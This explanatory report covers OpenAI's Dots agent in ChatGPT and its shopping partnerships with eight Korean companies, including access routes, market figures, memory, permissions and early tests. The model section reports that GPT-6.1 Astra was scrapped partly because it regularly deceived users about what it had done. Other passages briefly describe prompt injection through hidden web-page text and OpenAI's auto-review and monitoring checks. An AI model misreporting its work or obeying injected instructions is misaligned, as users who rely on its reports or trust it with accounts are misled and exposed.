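# OpenAI's Dots agent and Korean online shops

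## How AI agents shop, and where Koreans buy online

Dots is a personal AI agent inside ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. On 3 December 2026 OpenAI announced that Dots would work with eight Korean companies: Olive Young, Musinsa, NOL, Gmarket, Kurly, Yogiyo, Kyobo Book Centre and Hana Tour. Users would describe what they wanted in conversation, and Dots would find and compare products, check stock and delivery dates and, at some of the shops, fill the cart. Customers would still confirm the order and pay on the shop's own site (김, 2026, *오픈AI '닷츠', 한국 쇼핑 시장 진출…올리브영·무신사 상품 찾는다*).

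In the same week, Coupang and Naver, Korea's two largest shopping platforms, tightened their rules on outside agents. So how useful a shopping agent is in Korea depends on both what it can do and which shops allow it.

### Chatbots and agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching a shop and filling a cart, rather than only answering a question. 김 (2026), in *"추석 장 봐줘" 한마디에 구매·결제까지…AI 쇼핑 현실로*, illustrates the difference with cooking for Chuseok, the Korean autumn holiday. A chatbot can write a recipe for braised short ribs and a shopping list, which the cook then takes to a shop. An agent can be asked to buy the ingredients for the ribs and a dish of glass noodles, for a family of four, for no more than 150,000 won (about $113). It has to work out the quantities, search for each ingredient, choose among the available products, put them in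 a cart and proceed to the order.

Mistakes are more serious at the end of such a chain. If the chatbot gets the recipe wrong, the cook can search again, but a wrong order leads to a real payment and delivery. 김 mentions some likely errors, such as too much food for the family, an expensive product nobody wanted, or a bad substitute for something out of stock.

The line between chatbots and agents is less sharp in practice than in this example. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and many agents, including Dots at the Korean partners, stop before spending money. Dots is still an agent there because it takes the steps from the request to the full cart itself, and only payment remains.

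### Three routes into a shop

Suppose a customer wants a bottle of shampoo for a dry scalp, for under 15,000 won, by Friday. The agent can access a shop's products in three ways, which give the shop very different amounts of control.

One is a plugin, a connection that a company builds so that ChatGPT can query its products or services directly. The shop runs a service that answers a fixed set of requests, such as searching the catalogue, checking stock or adding an item to a cart. The agent turns the customer's sentence into a search with a product type and a maximum price. The service returns a list of matching shampoos with prices, sizes and delivery dates, in a form that software can read without looking at a web page. The agent shows the customer a few of them. After the customer picks one, the agent sends a second request to add it to their cart, which works only if they have linked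 an account at the shop. The customer then opens the shop's site or app and pays.

The shop has to build this connection and keep its product data good enough for agents to use. If nothing in the catalogue marks a shampoo as suitable for dry scalps, the agent may never find it. In return, the shop knows that a request comes from an agent and through whose service, and it chooses which requests to answer. It can offer search without a cart, for example. But it doesn't see the customer's conversation with the agent. It receives a search for shampoo under 15,000 won, and learns why the customer turned down the first two bottles only if the agent passes that on.

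A protocol lets an agent also place the order. It is a shared set of rules for the messages that two computer systems exchange, so a shop need not build a separate connection for every agent. OpenAI used a protocol for Instant Checkout, its 2025 method of buying inside ChatGPT. The customer picks the shampoo in the chat, and ChatGPT sends the shop the product, quantity and delivery address. The shop's system replies with the full price, including delivery. When the customer confirms, ChatGPT passes on the means of payment, and the shop charges it and sends the bottle as it would for any other order.

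This requires the shop to open its prices, stock, delivery charges and order system to outside messages, which is a bigger commitment than answering searches. The shop receives a complete order with a name and address, and it can refuse individual orders, for example when the last bottle has just sold. But the customer never visits the shop's site, so the shop has no page on which to advertise a conditioner and no record of what else interested the customer. The arrangement with the eight partners does not go this far, because the customer completes the purchase on the partner's own site.

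With browser access, the shop builds nothing, because the agent uses the ordinary website, clicking and typing as a customer would. It types "shampoo dry scalp" into the search box, sets the price filter, opens a few product pages, reads the delivery terms and adds a bottle to the cart. OpenAI sold a product that could do this well before Dots. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, July 2025) describes an agent with its own virtual computer and browser that could buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four and asked the user's permission before a purchase. Muse, an agent that the American company Meta released in September 2026, also uses its own browser to reach websites that have no special channel for software.

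In principle, the agent can shop anywhere a person can, but it has to use pages designed for people and read whatever text they contain. OpenAI warned in 2025 of prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page to make an agent do something its user never asked for, such as hand over private data. Having the user confirm each purchase reduces this risk but does not remove it.

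Browser access is the hardest route for shops to police. Nam (2026), in *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping*, reports that Coupang has had difficulty detecting agents because they use customers' own accounts, buying products and posting reviews as ordinary shoppers do. The shop still gets the sale, but it loses a reliable record of what a person searched for, clicked on, and looked at but skipped. If an agent goes straight to one shampoo, the shop records less behaviour, and if it opens forty pages to compare them, the record is misleading.

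A shop can still refuse agents by forbidding them in its terms of use, stopping them from logging in or blocking their traffic, and it can do this selectively. SSG.com, a mid-sized Korean platform, lets agents place orders but does not let them contact customer service for the user. Coupang's revised terms require agents to have its prior written approval or use a method of access that it permits. When Nam asked Dots to buy a six-pack of two-litre bottles of water from Coupang, Dots failed to get into the website. This single attempt does not establish whether Coupang's systems blocked the agent or something went wrong on OpenAI's side.

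Whether an agent has permission therefore matters as much as how it connects. An approved agent has the platform's permission to operate within limits the platform sets, while an unapproved agent has only the customer's permission. A plugin or protocol implies the shop's approval, because the shop had to do something to make the connection work. Browser access doesn't, since the shop may welcome the agent, tolerate it or not know it is there.

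### The Korean market

Koreans spent 24.67 trillion won ($18.59 billion) online in October 2026, 6.7% more than a year earlier, according to The Korea Herald's *Online shopping sales up 6.7% in October on foodstuffs, automobiles* (2026). The figure comes from the Ministry of Data and Statistics, formerly Statistics Korea. Purchases made on phones and other mobile devices accounted for 79% of the total. *온라인 장바구니 3분의 1이 '먹거리'…8월 거래액 증가분 절반 차지* (김, 2026) reports that goods bought online made up 29.2% of all retail sales in August, 1.2 percentage points more than a year earlier.

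"Online shopping" in these statistics includes services such as food delivery and travel as well as parcels. The largest categories in October were food delivery (15.4% of spending), food and drink (14.1%), and travel and transport (13.0%), according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's October online shopping grows 6.7 pct on automotive, food demand* (2026). OpenAI has partners in all three. Yogiyo delivers restaurant meals, Kurly sells groceries, NOL offers places to stay, and Hana Tour sells package holidays. Of the other four partners, Olive Young sells cosmetics and health products, Musinsa sells clothes and shoes, Kyobo Book Centre sells books online and in its own branches, and Gmarket is a general marketplace.

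That is a wide range of goods, but it leaves out Coupang, the shop where Koreans spend the most. Coupang is known for Rocket Delivery, a next-day service that rivals have found too expensive to copy nationwide. Credit and debit card payments to Coupang reached an estimated 5.09 trillion won in July 2026, the first month above five trillion, according to 구's *'쿠팡 독주' 맞서는 이커머스…퀵커머스·예약배송 '틈새 공략'* (2026). All online spending that month came to 25.1 trillion won, according to NewsTomato's *시장 커지는데…중위권 플랫폼 '고사 위기'* (2026). Those figures give Coupang roughly a fifth of the market, though its figure is an estimate of card payments alone, while the official total includes every means of payment.

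Coupang's card payments were about ten times those of the next general marketplaces, Gmarket and 11st, combined, according to 구. If so, those two together account for roughly 2% of online spending, and Gmarket, the only general marketplace among OpenAI's eight partners, accounts for less than that. A Dot that can search Gmarket has access to a broad catalogue, but its user probably made most of their past purchases elsewhere.

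Naver is harder to rank because it is primarily a web portal and search engine, the largest in the country, and it sells a great deal of advertising to merchants who want to appear in its results. NewsTomato's *쿠팡 9월 앱 이용자 소폭 증가...알리·테무·네이버는 감소* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm WiseApp that Naver's separate shopping app, Naver Plus Store, had 8.2 million users in September 2026. Coupang had 33.8 million, the Chinese apps AliExpress and Temu had 9.1 million and 8.4 million, and Gmarket had 6.6 million. These figures are a poor basis for ranking Naver because they count people who open an app, not money spent, and leave out everyone who shops through the portal.

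Several well-known platforms smaller than these two are shrinking while the market grows. NewsTomato found that revenue fell by 15.2% at 11st and 10.5% at SSG.com in the first half of 2026. Such companies have reason to welcome shopping agents. An industry official told Nam that Koreans usually begin a purchase on Naver or Coupang, and that agents give other platforms a chance at some of that traffic.

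### ChatGPT's reach in Korea

How much traffic there is to win depends on how many people use ChatGPT. Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea*, cites the app-tracking service Mobile Index, which put monthly users at 18.76 million in October 2026, 43.8% more than a year earlier. The average user spent 163 minutes on the app that month. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, came second among the AI apps tracked, with 2.1 million users. These figures leave out people who use ChatGPT only on the web, so the true audience is larger. WiseApp separately estimated 24.7 million users for September, according to ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026), an article credited to the outlet's "AI editor". The two estimates differ by about six million, so neither should be treated as precise.

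ChatGPT has not drawn these people away from Naver. 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] "韓 챗GPT 이용자 10명 중 9명은 네이버도 함께 이용"* reports, from the same Mobile Index data, that about 91% of ChatGPT's app users in October also used the Naver app, while 36.4% of Naver's users also used ChatGPT. Given 18.76 million ChatGPT users, those percentages imply that about 47 million people use the Naver app, in a country of roughly 52 million. That figure is a much better guide to Naver's position than the 8.2 million on its shopping app. An industry source quoted in the article regards the two services as complementary, with Naver stronger in shopping and in reviews from actual buyers. If that is right, Dots would have to change a shopping habit that ChatGPT has not changed so far.

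Not everyone who has ChatGPT has a Dot. Korea already ranked third in the world in use of Dots at the end of November, according to 이데일리's *챗GPT 출시 4년…韓 닷츠 이용 세계 3위, 질문 넘어 업무로* (2026), but the ranking doesn't show how many people use them. OpenAI didn't begin extending Dots to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, until 3 December, the day it announced the Korean partners, and the rollout was in stages.

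## Dots, the agent inside ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its yearly conference for software developers. A user sets up a Dot inside ChatGPT, gives it a name and talks to it in one long-running conversation. Unlike an ordinary chat, the Dot keeps working after the user closes the app.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots*, described Dots as agents "built to handle everything". Many of the early examples involved office work. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own teams used Dots to investigate software bugs as soon as someone reported them. The company's December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, prominently features household errands. In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts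 a refund request once the user approves.

### A computer of its own

Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it runs on OpenAI's machines and not on the user's phone or laptop. The television example depends on this, because the Dot has to check the price repeatedly for weeks. It can do this while all the user's devices are off, and send a message when the price falls.

Users can message or call a Dot in ChatGPT, or reach it through the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. They can open its computer at any time to see what it is doing. With permission, a Dot can also work directly on a user's laptop.

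A Dot can use a shop through a plugin or through the browser on its cloud computer. At launch, plugins connected Dots to more than 4,000 apps. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*, reports more than 10,000 plugins by December and mentions the American grocery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. The two figures may not be comparable, since one counts apps and the other plugins. Many shops have no plugin, so a Dot has to use their websites.

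A Dot can probably fill a cart faster through a plugin than by clicking through pages, because few shops built their websites for agents. Dan Shipper, who tested Dots before the launch for the technology publication Every, describes a similar problem with Google Docs in *Vibe Check* (2026). When a Dot wrote a document there through its browser, the edits appeared very slowly because Google didn't build the program for agents. The delay disappeared in OpenAI's own document editor.

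Speed matters less if nobody is waiting. After a week with a Dot, Vieira (2026) described requesting things before going to sleep and finding them done in the morning (*Pedir as coisas antes de dormir e encontrá-las feitas ao acordar*). For a weekly grocery order, an agent that takes an hour overnight would be no worse than one that takes a minute, but it would be too slow for ordering dinner.

### What a Dot remembers

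A Dot learns its user's preferences, way of thinking and expected standard of work as the two work together, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post. Сизов reports that it also draws on the user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. So if the user discussed a dry scalp with ChatGPT in the spring, even a new Dot may take that into account when it looks for shampoo in December.

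This is the basis for the promise of more personal shopping, and it means that the agent, not just the shop, holds personal knowledge about the customer. A shop knows what a customer bought and looked at on its own site, while a Dot may know why the customer turned something down and can use what it learned at one shop when it searches another.

At the start of December, users could not delete a single memory from a Dot without deleting the whole Dot and everything else it had learned. Suppose someone buys a hair-loss treatment for a relative through a Dot, and the Dot afterwards treats hair loss as the user's own concern. Dots learn from feedback, so correcting it may well be enough to change its suggestions, but the record of the purchase stays in the Dot alongside the correction. To erase that record, the user also has to give up months of useful preferences, and they lose more the longer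 they have kept the Dot.

A setting in the user's account determines whether OpenAI may use a Dot's work to train its models. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) recommends checking this setting before letting a Dot log in anywhere.

### The model

At launch, Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's language models. The choice drew attention because OpenAI had announced the day before that it had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. One of that model's faults was that it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a report by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives were careful to reassure users that Dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, meaning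 it behaves more as its developers and users intend.

That fault would be serious in a shopping agent, because a user who leaves it an errand overnight relies on its report of what it did. If a Dot reported comparing prices at six shops when it had looked at two, the recommendation would look the same. The user could find out by going through the Dot's activity, but they would then be doing much of the work themselves.

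It is unclear whether Dots still ran on GPT-6 Astra in December. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Samir Ahmed, who led the work on Dots, attributed the wider release to progress in the efficiency and capability of OpenAI's models. That could mean a newer model or a more efficient way of running the same one, so test results from September may not describe the agent that Korean shoppers now have.

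### Permissions and checks

OpenAI has put several controls on a Dot's access to the user's accounts. The user manages some of them, and others run automatically.

The user chooses which apps to connect to a Dot and, through a setting, which websites its browser may open. A Dot without access to the user's email, for example, can't leak or misread the messages in it. The user also defines what the Dot may do on its own and can add preferences in Custom Rules, a feature OpenAI introduced in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

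The useful errands need a lot of access. To notice that the television has become cheaper, a Dot has to read the receipt, which usually means reading the inbox. Someone who connects an email account for the receipts gives the Dot access to emails about medical appointments too. Users must set these permissions before they know what the Dot will do with them.

Before a Dot takes an action that could affect the user's accounts or share information, the action must pass a check that OpenAI calls auto-review. OpenAI describes this check as separate from the Dot's own work. The separation matters because a Dot misled by hidden text on a web page, an attack known as prompt injection, can't reliably judge whether to proceed. A second check may still stop it from, say, sending the user's address to a stranger.

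Auto-review is much less likely to help with a bad purchase, because putting the wrong shampoo in a cart doesn't look like an attack or a leak. The user therefore still has to check the cart. Riley reports that OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because Dots "can still make mistakes".

A stricter limit applies when a Dot has no task. It then looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research, but its connections to the user's apps are read-only, so it cannot send a message or change anything. This prevents an always-on agent from acting on an idea that nobody asked for. One early tester outside OpenAI had forgotten to bill a publication. His Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

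The rule doesn't limit what the Dot reads, so a person who never asked for help with money may still find that the Dot has read their bills. As Riley describes it, the rule also covers only unprompted work. If the user says "keep us stocked with shampoo", every later search and full cart belongs to a task that the user assigned, perhaps months earlier. The rule apparently doesn't apply to that work, though the other controls still do.

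OpenAI also runs a monitoring system that can pause or stop a Dot over a safety concern. Auto-review checks an action before it happens, whereas monitoring can interrupt an agent already at work, which is useful if something goes wrong gradually. Again, a disappointed customer is not the same as a safety concern, so monitoring probably wouldn't stop a Dot that spent three hours comparing the wrong products.

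The activity view, which OpenAI added in December, shows users what a Dot is doing. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a profile page that lists what a Dot is working on, what it is monitoring in the background and what it has finished. Users who check the page can remove tasks they no longer want.

### Signing in with saved passwords

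Since 2 December, a Dot has also been able to log in to websites with passwords the user has saved in ChatGPT's own password manager or in 1Password. This matters for shopping because most carts, delivery addresses and order histories are behind a login.

According to Xcelcor, a site about online security, the Dot asks to sign in when it reaches a login page, and the user checks the website's address and approves one of the saved logins. The Dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning visitor.

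According to OpenAI, the AI model never sees the password with 1Password. A web page with hidden instructions therefore can't trick the model into revealing it. OpenAI made a similar promise in August, before Dots existed, for the browser in ChatGPT Work, its tool for handing longer tasks to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* explain that the user typed the username and password into a login screen and ChatGPT saw neither. Since the December change, the user no longer has to type them, which also removes a moment when the user might have reconsidered.

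Users still need to check the address of the page, since a fraudulent copy of a shop's login page can look exactly like the real one. They also need to watch what the Dot does after they approve the login, because it is then inside the account, even without having the password. A shop account often contains an address, years of purchases and a saved card. Auto-review still checks actions that affect the account, and paying through OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which is available only in the United States, requires approval each time. But hiding the password only protects against password theft and doesn't stop a misled agent that has already signed in.

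OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it. A cautious user could clear a shop's cookies after each errand, but would then have to approve the login again next time. In August, OpenAI let ChatGPT Work users delete their browsing data for one site or all sites.

A saved password doesn't make a Dot an approved agent. At Coupang, signing in this way could still break the platform's terms.

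### Early tests

Reviewers in September liked Dots and found it unreliable, sometimes in the same article. Shipper used one, named Boo, for several days before the launch. It sorted incoming email and Slack messages. When he was rescheduling a flight, Boo warned him that the new time would clash with a meeting request he had not yet read. Boo soon became his main way of using ChatGPT.

He still advised most readers to wait a week or two. He had frequent problems with permissions, messages went missing, and the Dot often failed to connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. Both he and the Dot became confused about whether it should be working on its own computer, in the app's browser, or in a separate conversation it had started and was supervising.

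Each of these faults would cause trouble when shopping. If the message "get the unscented one" is lost, the cart will contain the wrong bottle, and the user will reasonably think they had dealt with it. A Dot that can't connect to a browser can't use a shop that has no plugin. But Shipper tested an unfinished version and expected OpenAI to fix many of the problems within weeks. His account is good evidence of how an agent like this fails, but not of how often Dots failed in December.

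Newton had a smoother experience in what he called limited testing. His Dot, Kicker, turned down a radio interview that conflicted with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. The form is the closest of these tasks to shopping, because the Dot had to collect facts from several places and put them in the right boxes. Newton was more impressed with Dots than with the other agents he had tried. In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), Voorhees also reported using his Dot, Puck, more and more in the days after the launch.

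These impressions come from technology writers with busy inboxes, who tested Dots on the work they had. Email is also a low-risk task for an agent, because a draft does no harm until someone sends it and its owner can quickly tell whether it is good. Shopping is harder to check, because a shopper looking at a full cart can see what the agent chose but not what it missed.

There is less evidence about shopping. Nam tried to buy water from Coupang through Dots, but the attempt ended before it reached a product. A test in June, three months before Dots, was more successful. For *ChatGPT and Claude can now order groceries for you*, Schwartz (2026) had both chatbots prepare an Instacart order. Both got the order right but ran into trouble at the checkout, where Schwartz thought the connection with Instacart still needed work. This result is encouraging for the arrangement in Korea, which leaves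 the checkout to the customer. However, the test covered one order on an American service, and OpenAI may have changed the connection since.

ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, draws on more than ten million anonymised interactions with real users. The most advanced models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, failed more than a third of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026). The benchmark tests models rather than finished products, so it doesn't give a failure rate for Dots. A Dot also has plugins, memory and an owner who can answer questions, which should help. Still, someone who delegates a dozen errands a month will probably have to redo some of them.

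### Plans, dates and limits

In September OpenAI started releasing Dots to its highest-paying customers, those subscribed to ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month, or Business Premium, a plan for companies. Altman told Ortiz that Dots needs a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* that by 20 November OpenAI was testing it on the $20 Plus plan. Keverenge adds that the trial was for selected subscribers.

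The full release to Plus subscribers followed on 2 December in the United States and from 3 December in Korea, in stages and at no extra cost. The Business Standard plan also includes Dots, which is on by default for companies on ChatGPT Enterprise.

At the same time, OpenAI extended Dots to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Korea ranked third in the world in use of Dots at the end of November, when most of Europe had barely started using the agent. Korean subscribers evidently took to it early, but the country could slip a few places in the coming months as European use grows, even if no Koreans give up their Dots.

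Plus and Pro subscribers must be at least 18 to use Dots. The age limit and the price make the potential audience for the Korean shops much smaller than ChatGPT's monthly audience in Korea, which includes free users. Meta's rival product, Muse, is free for most uses in the countries where Meta offers it. Altman said in September that people should expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", but gave no date.

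oaoage's *dots* (2026) reports that OpenAI has temporarily raised the Dots usage allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. Tasks that begin in Codex or ChatGPT Work count against the plan's allowance at the normal rate. Enterprise customers can use Dots free through 13 January 2027 and must pay after that.

Searching for one bottle of shampoo takes little computing power, but watching prices at several shops uses it every day, even when nothing changes. Subscribers who set up a dozen price watches in December, under the temporary allowance, may have to choose which to keep once the ordinary limits return.

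## What Dots can do at the eight Korean companies

OpenAI announced on 3 December that a Dot can turn a conversation into a shortlist of products or a full cart. How this works differs slightly among the eight companies. According to ZDNet Korea, a Dot suggests other products if the user changes the budget or another condition, and it can check whether the user can collect an item from a branch.

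How personal the result is depends on the information the Dot has about the user, and the Dot needs different information for a bookshop than for a cosmetics shop.

### Beauty, household goods and food

At Olive Young, a user might tell the Dot that their skin has become dry and dull because they aren't sleeping enough. In ZDNet Korea's example, the Dot suggests an overnight face mask, a heated eye mask and a pillow mist, a scented spray for bedding. It can add these to the Olive Young cart, and the user continues the purchase from there. A search for "dry skin" would probably have found the face mask but not the other two products, which are more for sleep, so describing the whole problem helps the user. It also helps Olive Young, which can sell three products instead of one, so the customer may want to ask the Dot which of them are worth buying.

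Olive Young holds a lot of its own personal information. 안 (2026), in *"전통 유통 기업 아냐"...CJ올리브영, AI 앞세워 '글로벌 테크 플랫폼' 도약*, reports that the company has 18 million members in Korea, more than 47 million customer reviews, and records of skin tests and purchases. It is also testing its own shopping agent, Tiki, with about a million customers in its app. Olive Young is developing Tiki to consider the skin type and colour tone that customers register through Skin Scan, a skin test that now works on a phone.

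In November, Olive Young said it was also working on connecting its product information to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. 안's description of the plan mentions only product information, not skin tests or purchase records. If the connection with Dots works the same way, Tiki will have more information about a customer's skin than the Dot, which will have more about the rest of their life, including why they are tired. A customer with sensitive skin would therefore need to tell the Dot about it, even if Olive Young already has that information.

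A Dot needs much less personal information at Gmarket, where it searches for household goods that suit a purpose and a budget, and compares them. Gmarket is an open marketplace where independent sellers offer similar and often identical goods, so a customer looking for a clothes rack for the balcony may find dozens that are almost the same but have different prices and delivery terms. Once the Dot knows the budget and the width of the balcony, most of the work is going through these offers.

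To recommend food, the Dot needs information about the people who will eat it. At Kurly, it recommends ingredients for a dish the user wants to cook or for a gathering. At Yogiyo, it suggests delivery meals to suit the number of people and the mood of the occasion. If one of six guests is allergic to shellfish, that matters more than anything the Dot has learned about the host over the past two months, but the Dot can only take the allergy into account if the host has mentioned it.

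A good suggestion at Yogiyo also depends on which restaurants are open and deliver to the address, which can change during the evening. Because the user places the order, a meal that was available when the Dot suggested it may be gone 15 minutes later. Groceries from Kurly are less of a problem because the host can plan them a day or two ahead.

### Books and travel

Kyobo Book Centre is the partner where using a Dot is most likely to lead to a visit to a physical shop. A user can ask for a book to suit a particular person and occasion, check which branches have it, and find out how to use Baro Dream, Kyobo's service for collecting books from a branch. ZDNet Korea reports that the Dot can explain the service but doesn't mention that it can reserve books, so the user probably has to do that.

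In this case the personal information is about the recipient, and what the Dot remembers about the user may get in the way. Someone who has discussed crime novels with ChatGPT all year doesn't necessarily want to give one to a retiring colleague. The user has to describe the colleague, and the Dot has to keep the two people's tastes separate, both when choosing the gift and the next time the user wants something to read.

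For travel, a Dot can compare places to stay on NOL and package holidays from Hana Tour by dates and budget. The two are hard to compare on price alone because a package usually includes flights, and often some meals and a guide, while the price of a room on NOL covers only the room. To compare three nights in Fukuoka fairly, the Dot would have to find the prices of flights and meals elsewhere and add them to the price of the room.

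A Dot with access to the user's calendar could be especially useful for travel, since it can rule out dates when the user has to be at work. But a non-refundable room booked for the wrong weekend may cost several hundred thousand won, whereas a user can return an unwanted pillow mist or put up with it. The travel examples sensibly end with a comparison and leave the booking to the user.

### An outfit for a wedding

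Musinsa's example best shows how an errand might go from start to finish. A user asks for something to wear as a wedding guest and shares photos of a coat, a skirt and a pair of shoes they already own. The Dot looks for a top to go with them. Suppose the wedding is in ten days and the user wants to spend at most 60,000 won.

The photos show the Dot the colours, how formal the clothes are and which part of the outfit is missing, all of which the user would find tedious to type. The Dot can turn this into a search for, say, a plain, soft-coloured winter blouse under 60,000 won.

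Musinsa built its search for such requests before Dots existed. Its Musinsa MCP uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside services. *무신사, 챗GPT 안으로 들어갔다…글로벌 AI 패션·뷰티 쇼핑 공략* (안, 2026) explains that Musinsa MCP considers the time, place and occasion, the weather and season, the price range, preferred brands and customer reviews. Users don't have to know the name of a product or brand. Dots probably uses this technology or something similar.

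The Dot then shows a few tops with their colours, stock and delivery dates. The user might reject an ivory blouse because guests at Korean weddings avoid white, and ask for something darker. The Dot searches again and finds a navy one that should arrive in three days. The user opens it in Musinsa's own store, chooses a size, checks the address and pays.

ZDNet Korea reports that the Dot can check stock, while iNews24's *'문 열어주되 열쇠는 쥔다'…유통업계, 對AI 쇼핑 주도권 사수* (2026) says the actual check and the purchase both happen in Musinsa's store. Both may be right, because the Dot's search can show what Musinsa listed as available at the time, but only the store can confirm that the blouse is still in stock when the user orders it.

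Only some of the information behind this result is personal. The reviews, the season and the rule about white are the same for every guest. The budget and date narrow the choice, but many other guests will have similar ones. The photos make the biggest difference, because someone with a green coat and brown shoes should get a different blouse. The Dot's memory could also add details, such as the user's dislike of tight sleeves.

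So most of the personal information comes from what the user shared for this errand, and very little from months of memory. A Dot created that morning could do nearly as well. That is good news for users who worry about how much a Dot remembers, but it also means an always-on agent matters less in this example than OpenAI might like.

The example leaves out size and fit, which are among the main risks of buying clothes online. A photo of a coat on a hanger shows little about its owner's measurements, and indoor lighting can make navy look black. Past orders in the user's Musinsa account could help with sizes, but neither outlet mentions Dots using them. It would help to give the Dot the user's size and, if the color has to match exactly, to photograph the skirt by a window.

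### Can a Dot pay at Gmarket?

Accounts agree that Musinsa purchases take place in Musinsa's store, but they conflict on where Gmarket purchases take place. ZDNet Korea reports that users must give the final confirmation and pay on the partner's platform themselves, and it mentions no exception among the eight companies.

iNews24 describes a Dot going further at Gmarket. An agent that Gmarket has approved in advance can search for products and compare discounts within agreed limits. If the user asks it to buy something, it can fill the cart and continue to payment, using the delivery address and payment method already saved in the account.

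The companies' statements do not make clear whether Dots can pay for orders. 이데일리's *AI 비서로 쇼핑부터 주문까지…G마켓·요기요, 닷츠와 협력* (2026) reports that Gmarket had prepared the technical environment for Dots to enter its site directly and carry out "shopping-related tasks", which may or may not include payment. A Gmarket representative quoted in ZDNet Korea promised customers a more convenient and efficient experience but did not mention payment.

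A few days later, *OpenAI brings ChatGPT pop-up experience to Seoul's trendy Seongsu-dong* (Lee, 2026) also reported OpenAI's position. Some platforms let users add products to the cart, but users have to complete orders and payments through each platform's own service.

The word "through" could fit both accounts. If a Dot opened Gmarket's own checkout page and used the card saved there, the payment would still go through Gmarket. It is unlikely to go through OpenAI, because *오픈AI 챗GPT Dots, 유럽 소비자에게 처음 열렸지만 결제 기능은 미국에 묶였다* (송, 2026) confirms that OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet works only in the United States. Gmarket's reference to entering the site directly also fits iNews24's version. It suggests that Gmarket may allow a Dot to use its ordinary website, where a signed-in agent can reach the same payment page as the customer.

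But ZDNet Korea specifies that the user does this last part personally, so the two accounts differ whichever preposition is used. Its version is better supported as a general rule, because OpenAI's later statement about all eight companies is consistent with it. iNews24's account is more specific about Gmarket but doesn't name its source. It is unclear from the available statements whether Gmarket has a wider arrangement than the other partners, or whether iNews24 described what Gmarket's system permits rather than what Dots currently does.

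Even if iNews24 is right, the user would probably still have to agree to the payment, since Lee reports that Dots asks for approval before important actions. But they would give that approval in a chat, where they see only what the Dot includes, instead of on Gmarket's checkout page, which shows the seller, the delivery charge and any discount just before payment. Until one of the companies clarifies this, a Gmarket customer with a saved card should assume that a Dot might be able to pay with it, and read any request for approval as carefully as a checkout page.

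It is still unclear which of the other partners let Dots fill the cart. ZDNet Korea gives Olive Young as an example and iNews24 adds Gmarket, but neither lists all the shops that allow it. This matters little for one blouse, but a Kurly order for six people may contain twenty ingredients. If the user has to find and add each one, the Dot has only provided a shopping list, which an ordinary chatbot could also write.

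### What was new in December

Koreans could already search two of the eight companies from inside ChatGPT. Musinsa launched its ChatGPT app on 9 June. Users could ask what to wear to work the next day or on a trip to Europe, or make a simple request such as a shirt for around 30,000 won. Selecting a product took them to Musinsa's store, where they could read the details and buy it.

Gmarket followed three months later with a plugin that let users find products in conversation and then sent them to the purchase page. 김 (2026) reports in *G마켓, 챗GPT 플러그인 연동…대화로 상품 추천* that Gmarket planned to launch it on 6 September. The plugin recommended only goods sold on Gmarket and had no payment function, according to ZDNet Korea's comparison of it with services from Naver and Kakao, which runs Korea's dominant messaging app. In October, iNews24's *"검색 대신 AI에 묻는다"…유통업계, '추천 선점' 경쟁* (2026) cited both connections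 as examples of shops that make suggestions based on a customer's budget, taste and purpose.

Personal recommendations were therefore not new in December, at least at these two companies. ChatGPT could also read photos well before then, so a user could probably have shared photos of the same coat, skirt and shoes in June and asked for a matching top from Musinsa. These recommendations look more impressive in a demonstration than the rest of the announcement, but they probably changed least.

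Dots adds the ability to work continuously. If the navy blouse is out of stock in the right size, a Dot could message the user when that size is back in stock. The Dot could also fill a cart where the shop allows it, which goes beyond the links that Musinsa's app and Gmarket's plugin originally provided.

The other change is the range of companies. With eight partners, a user could ask the same Dot for the outfit, a room near the wedding and a book for the train. People can try Dots with all eight companies at OpenAI's pop-up event in Seoul's Seongsu-dong district from 17 to 20 December.

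### Why the companies joined

The partners' public explanations are mostly that they want to be where customers start to shop. A Musinsa representative told ZDNet Korea that this starting point was spreading beyond apps and search boxes to AI services. Musinsa had said in June that it wanted to bring more ChatGPT users into its store and gain visitors from around the world. NOL Universe, the company behind NOL, hopes the connection will introduce its travel and leisure services to many users abroad.

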